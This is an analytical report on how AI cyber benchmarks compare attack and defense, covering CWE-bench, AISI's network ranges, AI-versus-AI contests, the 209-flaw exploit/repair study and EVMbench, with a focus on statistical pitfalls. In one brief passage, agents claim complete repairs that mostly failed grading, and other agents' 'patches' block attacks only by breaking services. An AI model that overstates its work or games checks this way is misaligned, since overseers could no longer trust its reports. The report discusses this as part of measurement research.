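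Sometimes the real task requires an attacker to find any flaw and a defender to fix them all. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server where several pieces of code build file paths from user input. An attacker needs only one vulnerable piece to read private files, while a defender has to find and repair every one. If there are four vulnerable pieces and each side has an independent 60% chance of spotting each one, the attacker finds at least one 97% of the time and the defender finds all four 13% of the time. This disadvantage for the defender is real, and a benchmark with a single flaw per program would not measure it.

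### Four attempts at each repair

CWE-bench, the benchmark that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built, shows how much retries matter for current agents. It has 250 repair tasks, each a real open-source program with newly planted flaws, and covers 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and its likely threats, but no hint of what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. It has one hour and no internet access. The score for each attempt is

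R = S × F

S is 1 if the exploits for the planted flaws no longer work and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the program's existing functionality tests still pass and 0 otherwise. As in BountyBench, a patch earns nothing unless it meets both conditions. Partial credit would be hard to defend here, because averaging S and F would give half marks to an agent that changed nothing, since the untouched program still works, and to an agent that blocked the attack by disabling the feature.

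Eleven agents attempted every task four times, and the table compares three of these agents. The last three rows are numbers of tasks. The DeepSeek figure for all four attempts is derived from its pass@4 and mixed results.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt (pass@1) | 67.1% | 64.2% | 57.6% |
| At least one pass in four (pass@4) | 79.2% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
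| Passed on all four attempts | 132 | 138 | 92 |
| Mixed results | 66 | 44 | 92 |
| Never passed | 52 | 68 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on the average attempt and on the best of four, but GPT-6 Astra leads by six tasks out of 250 when a task counts only if all four attempts pass. These differences are small. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted an item response model to the results, the top four agents' ability estimates had overlapping margins of error.

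Retries make a larger difference to the gap between GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek solves two more tasks than GPT-6 Astra when one pass in four attempts is enough, and 46 fewer when all four must pass. Giving both models the same number of attempts, rather than the same budget, is also a choice. An average attempt costs $3.87 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.04 with DeepSeek, so one GPT-6 Astra attempt costs as much as about 97 DeepSeek attempts.

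The results also show that the retry formulas can't reliably convert one published score into another. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 67.1% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve 99% of the tasks at least once and 20% of them all four times. It actually solved 79% at least once and 53% all four times. Some tasks are easy for it and others nearly impossible, so retries help less and its results are more consistent than the formulas predict.

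### Counting the steps of an attack

Graded attack scores, like the flags in ExploitBench, are most useful when no agent reaches the final goal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

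Until April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps, so a binary score would have been zero for every model, regardless of how many steps it had completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

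Full completions are a coarse measure with so few runs. A model that succeeds 15% of the time would complete none of ten runs about one time in five, and three or more almost as often. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, and that one-run difference changes the completion rate by 10 percentage points.

A score of zero also does not show why a model failed. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI cautions that the failure does not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

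However, all 32 steps carry the same weight, as ExploitBench's flags do. An agent that improves from 31 steps to 32 gains 3 points of partial credit, even if the last step gives it control of the network. For the network's owner, the completion rate, which rises from 0% to 100%, is a better measure of that change.

Scores near 100% lose information in the same way as scores near zero. AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model can complete at a chosen success rate. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process on each. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that models remain comparable, and accepts that the scores understate what they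 can do.

By December 2026, scores on a much harder test had gone from the minimum to the maximum. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The attack capability is plainly real, but completion rates of 0% and 100% do not measure how close GPT-5.6 Sol came or how much harder a network the Astra models could have handled. As with the mismatched tests that Chapman and Chapman described, part of any gap between this jump and a gain in patching would come from the difficulty of this one network.

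GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for attack on Zero Energy and 64.2% for defense on CWE-bench, but these scores aren't directly comparable. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, whereas CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. Both rules make sense, the first for estimating the model's underlying ability and the second for estimating what a defender gets from the public product. Using the first for attack and the second for defense can only shift the gap in attack's favor.

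### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already disagreed about sudden jumps from zero in language models' scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps.

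Their explanation is that an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right. A language model writes its answer in small units called tokens, which in a sum might be single digits. If it gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of perfect answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. On a short test, a model at 50% might well score zero and appear to lack the ability completely.

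Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smaller models gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which score each answer as either 0 or 1.

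Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and tracked their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability the models gave the correct answer, a graded measure, had the same turning point. The Brier score, a graded measure of prediction error, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

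*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points. Their results on addition problems fell into separate clusters, which remained when a continuous error score replaced exact matching. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

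Schaeffer and colleagues' own analysis also relied on a threshold. They flagged BIG-Bench results as possibly emergent when an emergence score passed a cut-off. The score compares a model family's total improvement with its typical step from one size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four successively larger models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5. That is below the cut-off, although the last step looks like a jump by most standards.

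A jump in a binary metric can therefore be an artifact of the metric, but it may also be real. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that a real effect should appear under all reasonable metrics, and this test is the most useful part of the dispute for comparing attack and defense. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds when the metric, task selection and prompt change.

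### Checking whether the sign holds

An analyst can apply this test to a gap between attack and defense by listing every justifiable endpoint for each side, recomputing the gap for each combination and reporting how often the gap has the same sign.

In an invented example, an agent makes four attempts at each of 100 exploit tasks and 100 patch tasks. It passes 20 exploit tasks on all four attempts, 50 on exactly two, and 30 on none. It passes 47 patch tasks on all four attempts, 8 on exactly two, and 45 on none. The table shows the defense score minus the attack score, in percentage points.

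| What the defender needs | Attacker has one attempt (45%) | Attacker has four attempts (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| A single patch that works (51%) | +6 | −19 |
| One working patch in four, and a test that identifies it (55%) | +10 | −15 |
| Four working patches in four (47%) | +2 | −23 |

Defense leads in three of the six combinations, so a headline that AI is better at defense, or at attack, would not be justified. In the table, which side leads depends entirely on whether the attacker can retry. Evidence about alarms, account lockouts and the resources each attempt requires could show whether real attackers can.

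For a claim about uplift, the analyst would compare gains instead of scores. The list should then also include different scales, such as percentage points and log odds, because the gap may be a removable interaction that disappears on one of them. If a test awards points, as some tests of security investigations do, the list should include both the points and the share of fully correct answers.

The count is easy to manipulate, so the analyst should choose the endpoints before seeing the results and give a reason for each. Near-duplicate endpoints should not count as separate evidence. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 and pass@4 on the full set, the 100 public tasks and the 150 unpublished tasks, but loses on the number of tasks passed in all four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore leads on six of seven endpoints, but those six come from two measures applied to overlapping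 sets of tasks. Counted by measure, it leads on two out of three. Each difference also needs a margin of error, since a lead of six tasks in 250 could easily reverse on a new set.

Some conclusions hold when the success threshold changes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, whether it required success 50% or 80% of the time. By February 2026, its estimate at the 80% threshold had fallen to 4.7 months because newer models improved faster.

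Outsiders can run the check only if a benchmark's developers publish the result of each attempt, not just a single success rate. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released all 4,400 attempts on the public CWE-bench tasks, with the final patches and the grader's logs, so anyone can rescore them under another rule.

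## Experiments that run attack and defense on the same targets

When one benchmark tests break-ins and another tests repairs, a gap between the scores may exist only because one set of tasks was easier. A paired design avoids this problem by having the same AI system attack and defend the same machine, or exploit and repair the same flaw. Two research groups have used such designs to test whether AI is better at attack or defense.

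### A contest between copies of one model

In an Attack/Defense contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each tries to break into the other's while protecting its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such contests between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking exercises. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. Each contest lasted 15 minutes.

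The defending agent could log in to its own machine with full administrator rights, while the attacking agent started with only the address of the opponent's machine. Real defenders usually have this advantage too, but it means the results compare performance in two roles rather than attack and defense skills under equal conditions.

The platform gave points for capturing flags, files that prove control of an ordinary account (the user flag) or of the whole machine (the root flag). Teams also earned up to 200 points for keeping their own services available. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept all their services running. Only 3 of the 11 wins came from captured flags.

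Because the points showed so little, Balassone and colleagues read the agents' logs and recorded what each team had achieved. They counted initial access if the attacking agent could run commands on the opponent's machine or had logged in to it, and a patch if the defending agent had fixed at least one vulnerability. Each match had two teams, which gave 46 results for each role.

Attackers gained initial access in 13 cases (28.3%), and defenders patched a flaw in 25 (54.3%). A gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal (p = 0.019). Balassone and colleagues then applied stricter definitions of defensive success. Only 11 teams (23.9%) both patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and 7 (15.2%) did so without the opponent getting in. Neither rate differed significantly from the 28.3% for initial access, and the researchers concluded that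 the defensive advantage "disappears under operational constraints."

### Stricter endpoints for both sides

That conclusion depends on tightening the definition of defensive success twice while leaving the definition of offensive success unchanged. Balassone and colleagues also report that some attackers went further, with 6 teams (13.0%) capturing a user flag and 1 (2.2%) capturing a root flag. On defense, 28 teams (60.9%) at least detected a vulnerability in their own machine. The table shows the defense rate minus the attack rate, in percentage points, for every combination of attack and defense definitions.

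| Defense endpoint | Initial access (28.3%) | User flag (13.0%) | Root flag (2.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw detected (60.9%) | +32.6 | +47.8 | +58.7 |
| Flaw patched (54.3%) | +26.1 | +41.3 | +52.2 |
| Patched and fully available (23.9%) | −4.3 | +10.9 | +21.7 |
| Patched, fully available, no intrusion (15.2%) | −13.0 | +2.2 | +13.0 |

Defense leads in ten of the twelve cells. Attack leads only where its easiest endpoint meets one of the two strictest endpoints for defense.

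The count of ten overstates the case for defense. The columns are stages of the same intrusions and the rows mostly describe the same repairs, so the cells are far from independent. Detecting a flaw also does not protect a system until someone acts on it, and Balassone and colleagues suspect that the 15-minute limit cut off longer attacks, which would lower the root-flag rate in particular. Without the detection row and the root-flag column, defense leads in four of the six remaining cells.

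An analyst could instead define success for both attackers and defenders by the same harm. If the harm is any intrusion, attackers succeeded in 13 cases and defenders in 7. If the harm is the loss of the user flag, attackers succeeded in 6 cases, while 10 teams patched a flaw, stayed fully available and kept that flag, according to the published match results. Attackers still lead under the first definition and defenders under the second, so the result depends on whether the machine's owner cares about every intrusion or only those that reach something valuable.

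### Whether the patches kept anyone out

The 54.3% patching rate looks less impressive next to the break-ins on the same machines. Opponents broke into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 where it had not (24%).

There are too few cases to show that patching was useless. Some intruders may have arrived before the patch, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to attack and to patch. But a machine could have several vulnerabilities, and a defender got full credit for fixing one even if the others stayed open.

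Defenders also earned credit for patches on machines that had stopped working properly. On a machine named Illogical, one team's defending agent was credited with patching a flaw although the machine earned 0 of its 200 availability points. Balassone and colleagues observed that defending agents often lost availability by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as the remote login configuration.

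*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that reports "true" and "fake" defense successes separately. After an AI agent repairs a system, the test restarts the system, checks the service and repeats the attack. The defense is a "true" success only if the flaw is gone and the service still works, and a "fake" one if the attack failed only because the repair broke the service. A score based only on whether the attack fails would count both as good defense.

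### What "no significant difference" can support

Balassone and colleagues' data are too sparse to support their description of attack and defense as near parity once defense had to preserve full availability. The attack rate was 4.3 points above the rate for patching with full availability, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.6 points in defense's favor to 22.3 in attack's. When defense also had to prevent intrusions, attack led by 13.0 points, with an interval from 3.6 points in defense's favor to 29.7 in attack's. The second result is therefore compatible with an attack lead of 25 points, about as large as the defensive lead that the researchers called significant.

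A high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest difference that would matter, preferably in advance, and then rule out anything larger in either direction. Two rates pass at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the chosen limits.

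Suppose 10 points is the smallest difference that matters. For patching with full availability, the 90% interval runs from about 11 points in defense's favor to 19 in attack's, so the equivalence test fails. If both true rates were about 26%, an experiment would need roughly 330 independent results per role to have an 80% chance of passing. Balassone and colleagues had 46, and could not add more because the platform closed its contest service in June 2025.

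Later citations have simplified the result further. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the contest study, cites that study as finding no statistically significant difference between offensive and defensive agents. But the contest study's main hypothesis compared initial access with patching, and that difference was statistically significant.

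### Paired results and McNemar's test

The contest produced paired results, since each team both attacked and defended the same kind of machine. In a paired comparison, let b be the number of pairs in which only the attack succeeded and c the number in which only the defense succeeded. With n pairs in total,

defense rate − attack rate = (c − b) / n

Pairs in which both attack and defense succeeded, or neither did, don't affect the difference between the two success rates. In the contest, 8 of the 46 teams both broke in and patched something, 16 did neither, 5 only broke in and 17 only patched. The success rate for patching was therefore higher by (17 − 5) / 46, or 26.1 percentage points.

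McNemar's test measures how likely a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would be by chance. If attack and defense were equally likely to succeed, each of the 22 mismatched pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven or more would occur about 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, show that this exact version of the test is too conservative. In 88% of the 9,595 scenarios they calculated, its false alarm rate was below 3%, although the limit was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction and gives p = 0.011 here.

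Balassone and colleagues used a test for unpaired data and called it the more conservative choice, arguing that a paired analysis would only strengthen significant findings. Whether that is right depends on how the two results are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a relation for comparing two AI models on the same questions, which carries over to two roles on the same machines:

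variance of paired difference = variance of unpaired difference − 2 × covariance / n

If attack and defense tend to succeed on the same targets, their scores have positive covariance and pairing shrinks the margin of error. The covariance is negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails, and an unpaired test then understates the margin of error.

Initial access and patching were slightly positively correlated within teams, so pairing them reduces the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically shifts the estimate, from 9.9 points to 9.4. Pairing has the opposite effect for the strictest defensive endpoint, defense without intrusion. A machine that an opponent has entered cannot count as a success on this endpoint, so at most one side can succeed on any one machine. Pairing the results by machine raises the standard error from 8.5 points to 9.5 and the exact p-value from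 0.21 to 0.26.

### Forty-six results from nineteen machines

More seriously, both the unpaired test and McNemar's test treat the 46 results as independent, although the two teams in a match faced the same machine and four machine names appear twice in the results. If a machine's flaw is easy to patch, several defenders will probably patch it.

Survey researchers use clustered standard errors for grouped data like this, and Miller recommends them for AI tests too. On one reading test, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated grouped questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and found ratios of about 1.4 to 2.1, with larger errors when the groups were bigger or the questions within them were more alike.

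Grouping the contest results by machine raises the standard error of the patching lead from 9.4 points to 12.9. The 26.1-point lead is then about two standard errors, which is borderline significant.

Two machines, Circus and Illogical, contribute much of defense's lead. Each appeared in two matches, and in all eight resulting cases the team patched something but failed to break in. Without them, the count of patch-only cases falls from 17 to 9, while the count of break-in-only cases stays at 5. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 about 42% of the time. Dropping the two machines most favorable to defense after seeing the results would not be a fair test, but it would be risky to generalize from a result that depends so much on two machines out of nineteen.

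Results also varied by type of flaw. On machines with a command injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a program's input, attackers got in 8 times out of 16 and defenders detected a vulnerability 10 times. On the two machines with a flaw in their database queries, attackers failed all 4 times and defenders detected a vulnerability every time. Balassone and colleagues treat these breakdowns as exploratory because they assigned the categories from agent logs and the groups are small.

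### Scoring both sides by one outcome

The strictest defensive score depends on what the attacker does, so it falls when the attacker improves, even if the defender does nothing differently. The 13 break-ins capped it at 33 of 46 machines before anyone checked for patches.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score an AI defender by how much it reduces an AI attacker's success. They first run the attacker on a simulated network with no defender, then repeat the attack with the defender present. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag with no defender and none against the most effective defensive setup. In an exercise built for military training, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to 0, and in a simulated company network it fell by 45%.

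As in the earlier direct contest, these figures can be subtracted, but a defender could also score well by shutting down services that people need. The figures also compare an AI defender with no defender, so they don't measure what AI would add to a human security team.

Alias2-mini, a small model meant to run on a company's own computers, captured no flags when it attacked the simulated networks, but as a defender on the same platform it denied the attacker as many flags as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did. The defender's privileged access probably helped. In the company network, however, alias2-mini locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

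*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a follow-up to the contest study with the same main title, tested a planning aid based on game theory by giving it to one role at a time. It measured the share of Attack/Defense matches won and lost against a baseline without the aid. With only the attacking agent guided, teams won 33.3% and lost 42.9% in one scenario, and won 19% and lost 23.8% in another. With only the defending agent guided, they won 57.1% and lost 28.6% in the first, and won 25% and lost 15% in the second. A win means the same thing in all four cases, so the aid helped defense more than attack in these matches. However, the percentages are consistent with about 20 matches per setup, so a few different results could close the gap in the second scenario.

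### Exploiting and repairing 209 known flaws

Attack/Defense contests show how two agents perform against each other, but a match can end without either agent finding the flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gave agents separate tasks to exploit and to repair the same flaw. Its largest set has 209 publicly disclosed memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Deterministic programs, not language models, graded the results.

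| Model | Exploited | Repaired | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96.2%) | 178 (85.2%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (79.9%) | 120 (57.4%) | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77.0%) | 175 (83.7%) | +6.7 points |

Two models did better at attack than at repair, and one did better at repair. All three were tested on the same flaws, so the mix of flaws cannot explain why the direction of the gap differs between models. The pattern also holds within most categories of flaw. GPT-5.5 exploited at least as many flaws as it repaired in every category, while GPT-5.3-Codex repaired at least as many as it exploited in every category except one, which contained a single flaw.

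The totals alone establish some of these gaps. GPT-5.5 failed to exploit only 8 flaws, so it repaired at most 8 that it did not exploit. Even if it repaired all 8, the mismatched pairs would split 31 to 8 in favor of attack, and McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.001. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same reasoning gives a split of 89 to 42 at worst, which is also far from the even split expected by chance.

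GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 14 more flaws than it exploited. The strength of this evidence for a difference between the two success rates depends on how many flaws it both repaired and exploited, which the totals don't show. If it repaired every flaw it exploited, it also repaired 14 others, and p is about 0.0001. If the overlap was as small as the totals allow, it repaired 48 flaws it didn't exploit and exploited 34 it didn't repair, and p is about 0.15.

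Grouping also matters here because flaws in the same software project share code and tests. With the largest standard errors consistent with the totals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each have an attack lead of about four standard errors. Clustering by project would have to roughly double those errors to make the leads insignificant. In Miller's real examples, clustering raised the error by between 10% and a factor of three, so a doubling is possible but would require strong similarity within projects.

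### Results on undisclosed flaws

AI models' training data may have included published descriptions of the 209 flaws, or exploits or fixes for them. To reduce that risk, Heldt and colleagues built five nonpublic software environments. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and nobody had yet patched.

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of these environments and lower in three. In comparisons within the same group of weaknesses, repair averaged 0.50 and attack 0.33 in one environment, but repair averaged only 0.17 and attack 0.57 in another. On a separate set of cryptographic challenges, repair scored higher than attack in all three groups, including one where repair scored 0.75 and attack scored 0.

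An average across environments can hide differences between them. In a smaller experiment with the model GPT-6 Sol, Heldt and colleagues obtained complete results for 15 of 20 planned pairs of attack and repair tasks. Repair averaged 0.200 and attack 0.133, a slight lead for defense. Three of the pairs came from one environment, where every repair earned full marks and every attack earned zero. Without that environment, attack led by 0.167. Repair scored higher in three of the 15 pairs, attack scored higher in three, and nine were tied.

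Heldt and colleagues warn that such a difference between task scores "is not a scale-calibrated capability advantage." The two tasks have different success criteria even though they are built around the same flaw, and some scores are pass or fail while others allow partial credit. A 0.17 lead for repair in one environment therefore cannot be compared with a 0.40 lead for attack in another to determine whether models are better at attack or repair overall.

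### Which repairs count

The public and nonpublic tasks also appear to use different criteria for a successful repair. Heldt and colleagues say that patches for the nonpublic tasks had to preserve the program's functionality, and one patch that stopped the security failures but broke something else in the program scored zero. They mention no such requirement for the 209 public flaws.

*DeepDiff* (2026) shows that a patch can break a program's normal behavior and still pass weak checks. In its example, a program crashes on one input, and a faulty patch stops the crash by rejecting every name the program should accept. The patched program still builds, survives the crashing input and passes the developers' tests. *DeepDiff* catches the problem by running the original and patched programs on inputs that never caused a crash and comparing their behavior.

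If the repair totals for the 209 flaws include patches that stop the exploit but break the program, a stricter test of success would lower those totals. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already score higher on attack than on repair, would then show a wider gap. GPT-5.3-Codex scores higher on repair, but that lead would vanish if 14 of its 175 successful patches, or 8%, broke the program. That share is small compared with what Le and colleagues found: about a third of the exploit-stopping patches they examined failed the original developers' tests.

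The agents' own reports cannot replace a strict grader. In the nonpublic tasks with known scores, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, but 9 of those repairs did not earn full credit.

A still stricter measure is whether a repair withstands new attacks. In 92 of 524 overlapping test intervals, another exploit succeeded after the first had been stopped. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, including rounds in which the repair failed to build or broke the program.

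### A crossover between two models

On the 209 flaws, the attack score rises from 77% with GPT-5.3-Codex to 96% with GPT-5.5, while the repair score rises from 84% to 85%. Attack starts below repair and ends above it. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that such a crossover is the only kind of interaction that no order-preserving change of scale can remove. Because the whole rise in repair lies within the range of the rise in attack, attack gained more on any scale that applies to both tasks and keeps scores in order.

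Attack scores rose through the same range in which repair scores barely changed, so this result also avoids the common objection that gains may be harder to achieve near 100% than in the middle of the range.

As with the BountyBench crossover, the conclusion fails if exploit and repair scores each need their own curve. The crossover also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex being better at repair than at attack. That lead may be due to chance if its mismatched pairs were near the 48-to-34 split. If more than 8% of its patches broke the program, the lead disappears and both models would be better at attack than at repair, with no crossover.

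The change in either score from one model to the next also doesn't measure uplift, because neither score has a baseline without AI. Heldt and colleagues point out that performance depends on the surrounding software and the budget as well as the model.

GPT-5.3-Codex exploited slightly fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.7, 161 against 167, but repaired many more, 175 against 120. Because these differences point in opposite directions, GPT-5.3-Codex is relatively stronger at repair however the two scores are rescaled. This conclusion does not require a shared curve. The six-flaw difference in attack could easily be chance, but the 55-flaw difference in repair is much larger. A functionality check could overturn the result only if it rejected far more of GPT-5.3-Codex's patches than of Claude Opus 4.7's.

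## Benchmarks that score finding, fixing and exploiting smart-contract flaws

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that holds money and pays it out automatically. Theft from one is easy to verify because a tester can run the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and check whether the attacker's balance went up. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite Balancer, a trading application that lost more than $120 million in November 2025 to an attacker who exploited the direction in which its code rounded numbers.

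Several benchmarks score AI agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. They use a different set of flaws for each task, unlike the experiment on 209 memory-safety flaws.

### EVMbench and its headline scores

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. Most of the smart-contract flaws in the benchmark come from public audit contests, in which independent reviewers compete to find problems in a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes. In Detect, the agent writes an audit report on a project and is scored on the share of flaws found by human auditors that it also reports. In Patch, it edits the code, which must then pass automated tests and resist the known exploit. In Exploit, it attacks contracts on a simulated blockchain, and a program replays its transactions to check whether they drained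 the funds.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that EVMBench uses a language model to check whether each known flaw appears in a Detect report, and gives partial credit to Exploit attempts that drain only part of the money. EVMBench therefore has a graded score for attack and a pass-or-fail test for repair, the reverse of the usual pairing.

| Mode | Flaws | Best score | Agent's model |
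|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

These figures appear in *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a post by the security vendor Cantina. Peng and colleagues give the same numbers of flaws for Detect and Exploit. Cantina concluded that exploitation "currently outpace[s] detection and remediation," and TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* also reported that agents performed better on exploits than on patches.

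OpenAI's page now gives GPT-5.3-Codex 71.0% on Exploit, down from 72.2%, and lists 117 flaws in total instead of 120. GPT-5's Exploit score rose from 31.9% to 33.3%. Both score changes fit the removal of a single Exploit flaw that GPT-5.3-Codex had fully exploited and GPT-5 had not. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 72.2% on 24 flaws is 17.33 points, and removing one flaw and its point leaves 16.33 points on 23 flaws, or 71.0%. The correction hardly affects the gap, but in so small a set one flaw can move a score by more than a percentage point.

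### Three different sets of flaws

The 45.6% and 72.2% come from different models, so the difference between them does not describe any one agent. GPT-5.3-Codex has the best score in both Patch and Exploit, and it scores 31 points higher in Exploit than in Patch. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors if each flaw counts as an independent result. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the choice of flaws could still account for much of it.

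The best Detect score, 45.6%, could come from an agent that found all 24 Exploit flaws and 32% of the other 96. Similarly, GPT-5.3-Codex's Patch score of 41.5% is equivalent to repairing 18.7 of 45 flaws. If those 45 include all 24 Exploit flaws, and every successful repair was among those 24, then it repaired 78% of the flaws on which it scored 72.2% as an attacker. Such an extreme overlap is improbable, but the published totals do not exclude it.

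An agent in Exploit mode normally receives no description of the flaw, so it has to find a flaw before it can exploit one. Given the same flaws and equal effort, an agent should therefore find at least as many as it exploits. An Exploit score far above the Detect score suggests that the flaws in the Exploit sample are easier to find, or that agents search harder when the task is to steal funds.

OpenAI offers the second explanation, that an agent in Exploit mode can keep trying until it has drained the funds, whereas agents in Detect mode sometimes stop after finding one problem. Stopping early is a weakness in an auditor, but better instructions might reduce it without improving the model's understanding of code.

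### Finding one flaw or finding them all

Peng and colleagues reran Detect with 26 combinations of model, settings and software tools, and Exploit with 15. They also reported how often an agent found at least one flaw in a project and how often it completed an Exploit task in full. The table compares five agents on these measures.

| Agent's model | Flaws found | Projects with at least one flaw found | Exploit score with partial credit | Exploit tasks fully completed |
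|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 75% | 58.3% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 60% | 61.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium effort) | 21.7% | 50% | 49.7% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 69% | 32.0% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 40% | 45.8% | 31% |

On the standard scores, four of the five agents do better at Exploit than at Detect. If finding any flaw in a project counts as success on Detect, all five do at least as well at Detect as at Exploit. This second comparison is unfair because some Exploit tasks contain several flaws and the agent has to exploit them all. With partial credit for Exploit, and still counting any flaw as success on Detect, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score clearly higher on Detect, Gemini 3 Pro scores lower, and the other two score within about a point on both.

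An auditor checking a contract before deployment needs the first column, while an attacker looking for one way in or a researcher hunting for a bug bounty needs the second. Attackers also have to find flaws, so detect scores are not purely defensive.

### Hints that reverse the order

OpenAI and Paradigm also tested giving the agent hints. In the original results, reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, hints raised the Exploit score from 63% to 96% and the Patch score from 39% to 94%. Peng and colleagues cite a version in which the Exploit score rises from 65.2% to 95.7%.

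The two increases came from different hints. According to Cantina, a medium-level hint about the broken mechanism produced 93.9% on Patch but only 73.8% on Exploit, so the 96% Exploit score must have required more help.

| Information | Patch | Exploit | Patch minus Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 39% | 63% | −24 points |
| Hint about the broken mechanism | 94% | 74% | +20 points |

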